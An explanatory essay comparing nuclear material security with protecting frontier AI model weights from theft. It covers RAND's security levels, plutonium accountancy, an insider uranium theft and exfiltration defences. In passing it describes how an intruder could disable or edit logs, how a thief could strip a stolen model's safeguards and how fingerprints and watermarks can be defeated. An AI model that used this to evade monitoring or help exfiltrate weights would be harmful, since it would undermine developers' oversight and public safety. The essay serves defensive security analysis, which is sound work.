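# How Fissile Material and Frontier Model Weights Differ, and What That Means for Security Cooperation

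## Nuclear security and the case for applying it to AI model weights

Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage, chiefly by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. States, including enemies, have cooperated on it since the 1970s through a treaty, common guidance and, from 2010 to 2016, the Nuclear Security Summits. Some people now propose similar cooperation to protect the weights of the most capable AI models, arguing that whoever stole them would hold something dangerous to everyone. Weights lack several of the features of nuclear material that made the earlier cooperation possible, although the proposal assumes they share them. How much this matters depends on which parts of that cooperation one wants to copy.

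### Fissile material and model weights

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei. The main fissile materials for weapons are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium containing at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than one percent. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and an operator must chemically separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Uranium ore is milled into a powder called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call this process lengthy, difficult and expensive. They add that enrichment capacity largely determines a state's "breakout time", the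 minimum time it needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

No one can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, however good the design. Anyone can copy a weapon design, but historical studies that Sastry and colleagues cite found that access to design information was often not enough for a country to acquire the bomb. Guards and alarms surround the material because a thief who steals finished highly enriched uranium skips mining and enrichment, which normally only a state can manage.

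Model weights are the numbers inside an AI model that hold what it has learned. Training adjusts them until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights, suitable chips and modest supporting software can then run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want the weights because they are the end product of all the scarce things that go into training, including data, engineering and computing power. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models.

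The thief pays none of that. According to RAND, the thief needs only two more things. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, argues that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weight file gives its holder a working capability at once.

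Stolen weights also give the holder a model that no one supervises. Developers train frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at the time) to refuse certain requests, and they monitor for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors with stolen weights could remove the safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains a company. The report says that no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft was known as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft, but the developer loses control of the weights either way.

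None of this applies to an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so guarding a particular copy achieves nothing.

### The RAND scale

Discussions of weight security mostly use a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. RAND calls these classes "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The scale addresses theft by exfiltration, which means copying the weights out of the owner's systems without permission.

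| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
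| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

An insider is a person with authorised access who steals or helps someone else steal. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

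The higher security levels are defined in less certain terms. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of its attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

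RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a survey of past attacks. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and had the experts rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level where the attack it addressed became feasible. The levels therefore rest on expert judgement, and the experts largely agreed only about SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is still the best common vocabulary available, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced it unchanged in July 2026.

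### Security, safeguards and arms control

Proposals for AI borrow from several nuclear arrangements that have little in common beyond the material they cover. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. Under this arrangement, the state that holds the material protects it. The IAEA trains the state's staff and helps upgrade its defences, but only if the state asks.

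Safeguards are meant to detect diversion by the state that holds the material. IAEA inspectors visit civil power plants and research reactors to check that a government without nuclear weapons has not moved material into a military programme, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) describes. States accept these inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Arms control limits the arsenals that states openly possess, as the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow did. Protecting a plutonium store from thieves does not stop the government from diverting the material itself, and two states can comply fully with an arms treaty while their stores remain vulnerable to theft.

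The relevant comparison for model weights here is nuclear security, but much of the writing on AI has focused on other areas of nuclear governance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies IAEA safeguards as the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main reference point, while granting that no historical analogy fully fits AI.

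This distinction matters because an objection to inspecting for diversion may not apply to guarding against theft. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published the argument that nonproliferation is easier for nuclear technology than for AI because only nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military work: a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. (The nuclear line is somewhat blurrier than that, since some civil programmes reprocess fuel and some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium.) Inspectors looking for diversion need such a line to tell violations from ordinary work, but guards don't need it to prevent theft, since the owner's intended use doesn't change what counts as theft. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds an enforcement problem in the Iranian case, where inspectors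 could identify non-compliance but consequences took decades. That problem doesn't carry over to theft prevention either, because it comes from having to coerce a government, which isn't necessary when the government wants the security to work.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Whether nuclear history offers useful lessons for AI is disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for such lessons. They fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Recurring objections in this literature are that AI is software and hard to detect, that it develops quickly, that private companies lead it, and that there is no shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

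Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, because authors use it for purposes that do not require the two domains to be closely alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely, including how the AI rivalry differs from the nuclear one. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a rival might see a similar AI proposal the same way. The comparison makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, since serious people once made them. Hatz also thinks it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI and which difference would make it fail.

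That last claim seems right, and it is the best reason to compare the two one property at a time. The review is weaker evidence that the analogy has been useful overall. Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear cases and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so the sample leans towards people who already thought the exercise worthwhile. Also, only a small part of the 43 works is about guarding material against thieves, and far more is about treaties, agencies and arms races.

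Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the opposing case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers. They give three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas the most consequential use of fission is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, it is hard to keep others from obtaining AI. They describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but AI has no equivalent input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them, rivals will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs, whereas even the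 crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

This argument is strong against an "IAEA for AI" but much weaker against protecting weights from theft, though each of its three points is still useful to a defender. Generality means that the owner cannot lock a model in a vault, because its value lies in wide daily use. Graduated value means that the harm from a theft depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of what the thief could have had anyway. Excludability is the most serious point, because guarding a model is wasted effort if an equivalent is free to download. But Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls delay competitors for a time, and weight security may not need to do more than that. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also rejects the nonproliferation frame and proposes instead to make good use of "adaptation buffers", the intervals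 between the first appearance of a dangerous ability at the frontier and its general spread. A theft in the first week would destroy that interval, so one can agree with Toner and still want strong security for weights.

Governments have begun to act as though some models are excludable. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, American authorities now use export controls to decide which models reach the public, and China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed.

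Sastry and colleagues develop the nuclear comparison for chips in more detail than anyone else in this dispute. They compare making chips from raw materials to making yellowcake from ore, and training a model above or below some level of capability to enriching uranium to a higher or lower grade. They note that the analogy is loose. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than uranium, and it emits no radiation for a border detector to find. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their production depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a set of nuclear-style institutions that rely on this physical scarcity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)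 also finds the parallels genuine, but adds that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. The nearest candidate is the leak of a weapon design, which spreads as easily as a file, but a bomb-maker also needs fissile material, which cannot be copied. Published or stolen weights let a person with moderate expertise bypass the huge amount of computing needed for training. Weights are easy to copy and nearly sufficient on their own, although a thief still needs chips to run them. This is the most important difference between weights and fissile material, and it argues against simply applying nuclear practice to weights. It also strengthens the case for guarding weights, because a thief can use them without a further step comparable to enriching uranium.

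### Four premises of security cooperation

States that help guard one another's plutonium assume four things: a theft anywhere harms everyone, the thief they fear is a third party, they can share security methods without strengthening a rival's arsenal, and an owner can notice a loss. These assumptions may not hold for model weights, so each needs to be tested separately.

Governments have a motive to cooperate on nuclear security because a bomb made from one country's plutonium can go off in another. Each therefore has a stake in securing the worst-guarded store, wherever it is. Something similar could be true of AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtained a model's weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. But it also warns that an adversary who steals weights could erase years of technological advantage, which would harm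 one side and benefit the other.

Whether rival governments can cooperate on security depends on who they think the thief will be. Washington and Beijing can work together against nuclear terrorists because neither expects the other to steal its material, since a state with tonnes of its own plutonium gains little by stealing more. Some small-scale cooperation continues. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear threats, co-organises an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security between Chinese and American experts, which met in Beijing in July 2026 although official channels were down. For AI, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* argues that the two governments share an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks by such actors, and a commentator quoted by the state-owned China Daily in June 2026 cited Cold War cooperation on nuclear risk as the precedent. But the two highest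 classes on RAND's scale consist of state operations, and Tech Policy Press traces the American controls on models partly to a suspicion that Chinese entities could use those models against American infrastructure. Nuclear programmes have also been targets of state espionage. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, though at that time only one side was close to having a bomb.

Under the third premise, one nuclear power can help another secure its weapons at little risk to itself, because fences, alarms and well-trained guards do not improve a warhead. However, Hatz reports a study by Ding of American nuclear assistance to the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that more complex technologies require close technical cooperation and a high level of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. Protection for model weights consists largely of software, chip design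 and knowledge of how attackers get in, so it is closer to these complex technologies than to fences and alarms.

Nuclear operators detect losses through material accountancy, which means measuring the material they hold and comparing the result with their records. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and if it is unexplained, the operator has reason to investigate. The method relies on theft removing material from the store, so it would not detect the copying of a weight file, which leaves the original in place.

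## Why an inventory can reveal missing plutonium but not copied weights

A nuclear operator's material accounts serve IAEA safeguards, but they can also reveal theft by the plant's own staff. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, note that the agency has no formal authority over such theft. Better national accounts still help operators notice it, as well as helping inspectors notice diversion.

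### How an operator balances the books

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the steps in accounting for nuclear material. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas so that staff can measure everything that enters or leaves each area and, when necessary, everything inside it. At fixed points, they weigh containers or read the volume in a tank, and a laboratory analyses samples to find how much of the contents is plutonium or uranium. Each result goes into a ledger. The opening stock plus additions minus removals gives the book inventory, the amount that should be in the area.

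About once a year, staff clean out the equipment as far as they can and measure everything present. This physical inventory closes the balance and gives the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. The book inventory is 105 kg. If staff then measure 104 kg, MUF is 1 kg. A negative MUF means they measured more plutonium than the books record.

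Whether a missing kilogram is alarming depends on the form of the material. If it is all in separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, staff count the items and check that they are intact. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other figure indicates a problem. In a bulk-handling plant, where the material moves as powder, liquid or gas, MUF is rarely zero, because powder sticks inside equipment and some material leaves in waste that is hard to measure accurately. The operator therefore combines the uncertainties of all the measurements into one standard deviation for the whole balance, and uses it to judge whether measurement error could explain the MUF.

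Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inventories. If a seal is intact, they can rely on an earlier measurement without reopening the container. Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of dissolved plutonium and cameras at the spent fuel pool. But according to Kuperman and colleagues, many other parts of such a plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover.

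The IAEA measures its success against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from critical masses. For material that could go straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity within a month.

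### What the yearly balance can miss

Large plants cannot meet that aim by accountancy alone. Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, illustrated the problem with Japan's Rokkasho plant, whose safeguards project Johnson had once headed at the IAEA. The operator has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026). Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1 percent, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. The IAEA expects a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance to have an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1 percent, which for 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

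The smallest loss that the balance would reliably reveal is larger still. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the threshold as 3.29 standard deviations, which meets two requirements. The first is that measurement error alone should set off an alarm no more than 5 percent of the time, which puts the alarm level at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. The second is that a real loss should be detected with 95 percent probability. A loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. The loss therefore has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of MIT used the same formula in 1990 and got 246 kg, which implies a slightly lower throughput.

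A thief who wanted enough plutonium for one bomb would take far less. That amount, 8 kg, is a tenth of a standard deviation, and losing it raises the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

For a time, the IAEA used the formula as a working standard because it could not meet the 8 kg goal. Lyman reports that the agency had apparently dropped that standard by 1991, and suggests that the change may have done more to hide poor performance than to tighten the rules.

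More frequent inventories would help, because the error grows with the amount of plutonium processed between them. If Rokkasho closed its balance weekly, it would process about 154 kg between inventories. With the same 1 percent uncertainty, the threshold would fall to about 5 kg, although a thief could still take less than that each week. Weekly inventories would be difficult, however, because a physical inventory of a large plant itself takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate what is inside running equipment, but Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6 percent for one such system at Rokkasho.

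The record at working plants is correspondingly poor. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Plutonium had collected in the gloveboxes (the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it), and measurements of it there were uncertain by about 15 percent. Even if all 69 kg was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes, and by late 1996 had brought MUF below 10 kg.

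In January 2003, Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than calculated. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the government later put the discrepancy at 59 kg and attributed it to a computational error. Officials attributed the other 147 kg to liquid waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA remained confident that no plutonium had been diverted. Kuperman and colleagues question how the government could have reached such precise figures for materials that are so hard to measure.

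Accountancy did eventually reveal a loss at THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. A broken pipe there leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a shielded cell. Several safety detectors were faulty, and the staff who kept the nuclear accounts were the first to notice a problem, when their figures for material sent and material received did not match. By then the leak was eight months old, much too late to meet the one-month goal, but the discrepancy led staff to search for the plutonium and find it.

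### The theft at Luch

In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research and production association in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Potter and Sokova (2002) describe the theft as the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for proliferation.

Smirnov explained the method in a 1996 interview, Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gets his first name wrong). The plant accepted "irretrievable losses" of around 3 percent during processing. Smirnov kept the real losses lower by working neatly and collecting every spill, which let him take about 1 percent a month. He carried the uranium out when nobody was looking, one or two sample vials at a time, each holding about 60 grams. He stopped when he thought he had about 1,200 grams, the amount stolen in a theft he had read about in a newspaper. Investigators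 later put the total at 1,538 grams.

No shortage appeared in the accounts because the stolen uranium replaced waste the plant expected to lose. Smirnov also weighed the material he handled and kept the records for it. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discards, that a thief can use to bring material unaccounted for (MUF) to a convenient value if nobody verifies them. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Smirnov worked alone, and the plant had no remote surveillance, radiation monitors or exit checks.

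The police caught Smirnov by chance in October 1992, and the inventory played no part in either account of his arrest. Smirnov said they came to the railway station for some neighbours who had stolen batteries, and arrested him because he was standing with them. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment.

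Still, having to take physical material limited what Smirnov could achieve. The material he stole contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, roughly an eighteenth of a significant quantity. At his pace, he would have needed five years or more to collect a full significant quantity.

### Counting copies and reading logs

In most respects a weight file is easier to account for than plutonium. None of it is lost as residue in pipes, and the owner can check it exactly by computing a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does. But an inventory can't reveal that the file was copied. If a store opens with one file, nobody adds or removes any, and it closes with one file, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. MUF is still zero if a thief copies the file, because copying doesn't change any of those counts.

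More precise measurement can help reveal stolen plutonium but not copied weights. If someone steals 10 kg of plutonium, the expected material unaccounted for (MUF) rises by 10 kg, and better instruments make that rise easier to distinguish from measurement error. Copying a model removes nothing from the inventory, so the expected MUF does not rise.

A developer could instead count copies, by keeping a register of every authorised copy, including backups and the weights loaded into the memory of each server that runs the model, and searching its systems for any copy not on the list. This is worth doing because a thief may prepare an extra copy on the developer's own machines before sending it out. Once the copy is on the thief's machines, though, the developer cannot search for it there.

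The other evidence comes from records of the copying itself. Access logs record which accounts and programs read the weights, and network records show how much data left and where it went. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying even terabytes of weights trivial for someone with unthrottled access, so network records are most useful where the developer also limits outbound data. Access logs are most useful where full reads are rare. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the complete weights. If a developer sets up its systems so that few programs read the whole file, one that does will stand out.

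An access log is weaker evidence of theft than a shortfall in plutonium. Removing plutonium from a store leaves less behind, and an inspector can detect the loss by measuring the containers at the next inventory, even if no one saw the theft and the thief falsified the ledger. Copying model weights leaves no trace in the file itself, and a log records the copying only if the logging system was working and covered the route the thief took. An intruder with enough control over the system can also turn off logging or edit the log afterwards. Even a complete log may be ambiguous, because loading the weights onto a new server and stealing them can both begin with the same read operation.

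Nuclear inspectors have similar worries about cameras and seals, and some of their remedies would suit a developer. The IAEA authenticates data to show that they came from a particular device, and collects frequent reports on the state of its equipment to detect tampering early. A developer can likewise send its logs to a separate system that the weights' administrators cannot alter. At a nuclear plant, however, cameras and seals supplement the accounts, and Kuperman and colleagues insist that they cannot replace better accounting. A developer protecting model weights has to rely entirely on the equivalent of cameras and seals.

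### Recovering what was stolen

Stolen uranium can only be in one place at a time, so once the police had Smirnov's containers, nobody else could use what was in them. Investigators can also weigh recovered material and compare it with the recorded loss to learn whether any is still missing. Smirnov, for example, had left a small sample at home. But Luch's records showed no loss to compare against. Smirnov recalled that the plant did not know what to do with the recovered uranium, because it could not add it back to the totals.

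Seizing a thief's computer achieves much less, because it removes only one copy of the weights and the thief may have made others. Investigators have no missing quantity to compare with what they recover, since the seized machine would hold the same complete file whether the thief had made no other copies or a thousand. Even if the thief deleted the file in front of witnesses, other copies could remain. Cryptographers have designed protocols for proving that a device has overwritten its memory, but these work only for devices that the investigators already know about.

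A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The copied model keeps working whatever the developer does to the original. A thief who keeps the weights secret does less damage than one who posts them online, but the developer cannot control what the thief does with them.

### Tracing the source

Investigators can also analyse stolen nuclear material to learn where it came from, a practice called nuclear forensics. The proportions of its isotopes depend on how an enrichment plant or reactor made it, and impurities may reflect later processing. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years, so the amount of americium in a plutonium sample indicates how long ago someone last purified it. The IAEA uses related methods for safeguards. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloth, and laboratories analyse individual particles a few thousandths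 of a millimetre across. To identify a particular plant, though, analysts need reference samples or records to compare with their results.

A stolen model is easiest to identify when investigators obtain the file. They can compare its weights with the original's, and an exact match across billions of them leaves essentially no doubt that the model was copied. If the thief has trained the model a little further, most of the weights will still be close to the original ones. A thief can disguise the file by reordering its internal parts without changing the model's behaviour, but investigators who expect this can use comparisons that ignore the order.

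Investigators will often only be able to send questions to the suspected model. The developer can prepare by training the model to carry a fingerprint, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt that no ordinary user would type. Further training may weaken the fingerprint, and a thief who learns the prompt can block it. Watermarks in a model's text are less dependable, because many come from the software that picks each word and not from the weights. A thief who runs the weights with different software will produce text without such a watermark.

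A developer could also make tiny, distinct changes to each authorised copy, so that investigators could tell from a leaked file which copy was stolen. This is the closest equivalent to tracing plutonium to a particular plant, and it could narrow the search for an insider. But rounding the weights, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, may erase these changes, and a thief with two copies can compare them to find where they differ.

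All of these methods require either the suspect model's file or a way to query it, and the owner has neither if a state runs a stolen model on its own closed network. A smuggler can hide uranium just as well, but an inventory may have alerted the authorities to look for it. A fingerprint that identifies a stolen model shows that a theft took place, but not how many copies exist.

### A difference of kind or of degree

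Bulk accounting performs so badly that the difference between plutonium and weights can look like one of degree. At a plant like Rokkasho, someone who took a single bomb's worth of plutonium would have about a 94 percent chance of not setting off an alarm at the yearly balance. The plant depends on guards, cameras and exit checks to stop that person, much as an AI developer depends on access controls and logs. An insider would hardly care whether the inventory raised the chance of an alarm by 1 percentage point or not at all.

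This argument holds for the yearly balance at a large bulk plant, but not much further. In a store of sealed containers, a simple count reveals that one is missing. Even at a bulk plant, a thief who wants more material has to remove more, which increases the shortage, whereas a thief of model weights needs only one undetected copy. The plutonium that went unaccounted for at Tokai and THORP was physically there, so better instruments and more frequent inventories could have found it sooner. Detecting stolen plutonium therefore differs from detecting copied weights in degree at a reprocessing plant, but in kind in a store. Recovery differs in kind everywhere, because recovered plutonium is no longer in the thief's hands, while a recovered copy of the weights may be one of many.

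Governments can give each other less assurance about model weights than about plutonium. After a break-in at a plutonium store, a state can invite foreign inspectors to count the containers, check the seals and confirm that nothing is missing. If the break-in were at an AI company, the inspectors could examine the logs and test the controls, but no inventory could show them whether anyone had taken a copy of the weights.

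## How far file size can do the work of physical mass

An operator whose inventory records miss a theft may still catch the thief at the gate. Radiation monitors at Luch would have made Smirnov's theft much riskier, because nuclear material emits radiation. A weight file emits no radiation, but it is so large that copying it out can take days or months if the developer limits how fast data can leave.

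### Radiation at the exit gate

A thief could carry enough fissile material for a bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*, a 2010 survey for American legislators, cites five Los Alamos weapon scientists who put the requirement at 26 kg of highly enriched uranium or 5 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. (The IAEA's figure for plutonium, 8 kg, is higher because it allows for losses.) The uranium would fit into a cube 11 cm on a side and the plutonium into one 6 cm on a side. But the thief cannot reduce the mass a bomb needs, and has to avoid packing too much material together because that could start a chain reaction.

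Fissile material also emits radiation that can reveal it, though plutonium is much easier to detect this way than uranium. A kilogram of plutonium emits roughly 60,000 neutrons a second, and a kilogram of highly enriched uranium about 3. A bomb's worth of plutonium therefore emits about 300,000 neutrons a second, and a bomb's worth of uranium fewer than 80. Few other things emit neutrons in significant numbers, so a high neutron count is good evidence of plutonium. To find uranium, a detector has to rely mainly on gamma rays, which both metals emit.

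A portal monitor is a fixed detector that vehicles or people pass at a gate. Many contain large sheets of a plastic that gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray strikes it. A sensor turns each flash into an electrical pulse, and the monitor counts the pulses. A common neutron detector is a tube of helium-3 gas that produces a tiny current each time a helium atom absorbs a neutron. Guards can also search vehicles with hand-held instruments. *Vehicle Monitors for Domestic Perimeter Safeguards* (Fehlau, Garcia and colleagues) compared hand-held searches with portal monitors at exit gates. Automatic vehicle monitors had become more common by 1997, according to *1997 Update for the Applications Guide to Vehicle SNM Monitors* (York and Fehlau).

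The monitor has to pick out the extra radiation from the natural background. Suppose the background produces 1,000 counts a second. Chance alone makes that number vary by about 32 (its square root), so a hidden source that adds 50 counts a second is hard to distinguish from a random rise. Over four seconds, the source adds 200 counts while the background of 4,000 varies by only about 63, so the source stands out. A slower pass therefore reveals weaker sources but holds up traffic.

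The plastic sheets cannot identify what is emitting the radiation. Some ceramics and cat litter contain enough uranium or thorium to set off the alarm, and staff then have to find the cause. Shielding can also prevent an alarm. According to the Congressional Research Service, a layer of lead would block the gamma rays from highly enriched uranium, especially if the uranium had never been inside a reactor and so lacked a trace isotope whose decay leads to very penetrating rays. Plutonium is much harder to hide. Lead shielding also forms a large, dense object that shows up clearly on an X-ray image, which is why Congress required both radiation and X-ray scans for containers bound for the United States.

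### How long a weight file takes to copy

For weights, the equivalent of mass is the size of the file. It depends on how many parameters (learned numbers) the model has and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. Dividing the size by the speed of the outbound connection gives the shortest time in which a thief could copy the file out:

transfer time = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ outbound rate

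A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. On a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. On a good home connection of 100 megabits a second, the copy would take about 22 hours. If the developer let only 10 gigabytes out per day, the theft would take 100 days.

One trillion parameters is a realistic model size. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral published the weights of a model that size in October 2026. Developers of closed models seldom disclose their models' sizes, so open-weight models are the best guide to file sizes.

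DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024, uses about 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, as in the example. Its 685 billion parameters take up 687.9 gigabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*. Newer models use fewer bits per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many, but Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) gives its size as only 865 gigabytes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

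| Model | Parameters | File size | Bits per parameter | Time to copy at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 160 GB | 4.5 | 16 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 688 GB | 8.0 | 69 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 4.3 | 87 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 4.2 | 89 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 156 days |

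Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but its file is only 2.3 times as large. RAND expected in 2024 that frontier models would grow substantially, making theft easier to monitor or prevent. The models did grow, but their files grew more slowly, so file size helps a developer monitor or prevent theft less than the parameter counts suggest.

A limit on outbound data only has to make copying the weights take longer than the developer needs to notice the theft and cut the connection. For a 1-terabyte file, the cap must be below about 143 gigabytes a day if the developer needs a week, and below 10 gigabytes a day if it needs 100 days. A low cap is therefore of little use if nobody is watching the traffic. If the developer cuts the connection halfway through, the thief is left with a model that doesn't work because half its layers are missing.

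### What developers do about outbound data

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described such a limit in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own scale and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights out. Anthropic presented many of its more than 100 new controls as established practice elsewhere, but described this one as more unusual and experimental.

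Anthropic called the controls preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken through much of its other security would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected. That implies the limits were not yet that low in May 2025, and the company published no figure for them. An outbound limit is valuable because it could still work after other defences have failed. A portal monitor has the same advantage, since it can detect material leaving the vault however the thief got in.

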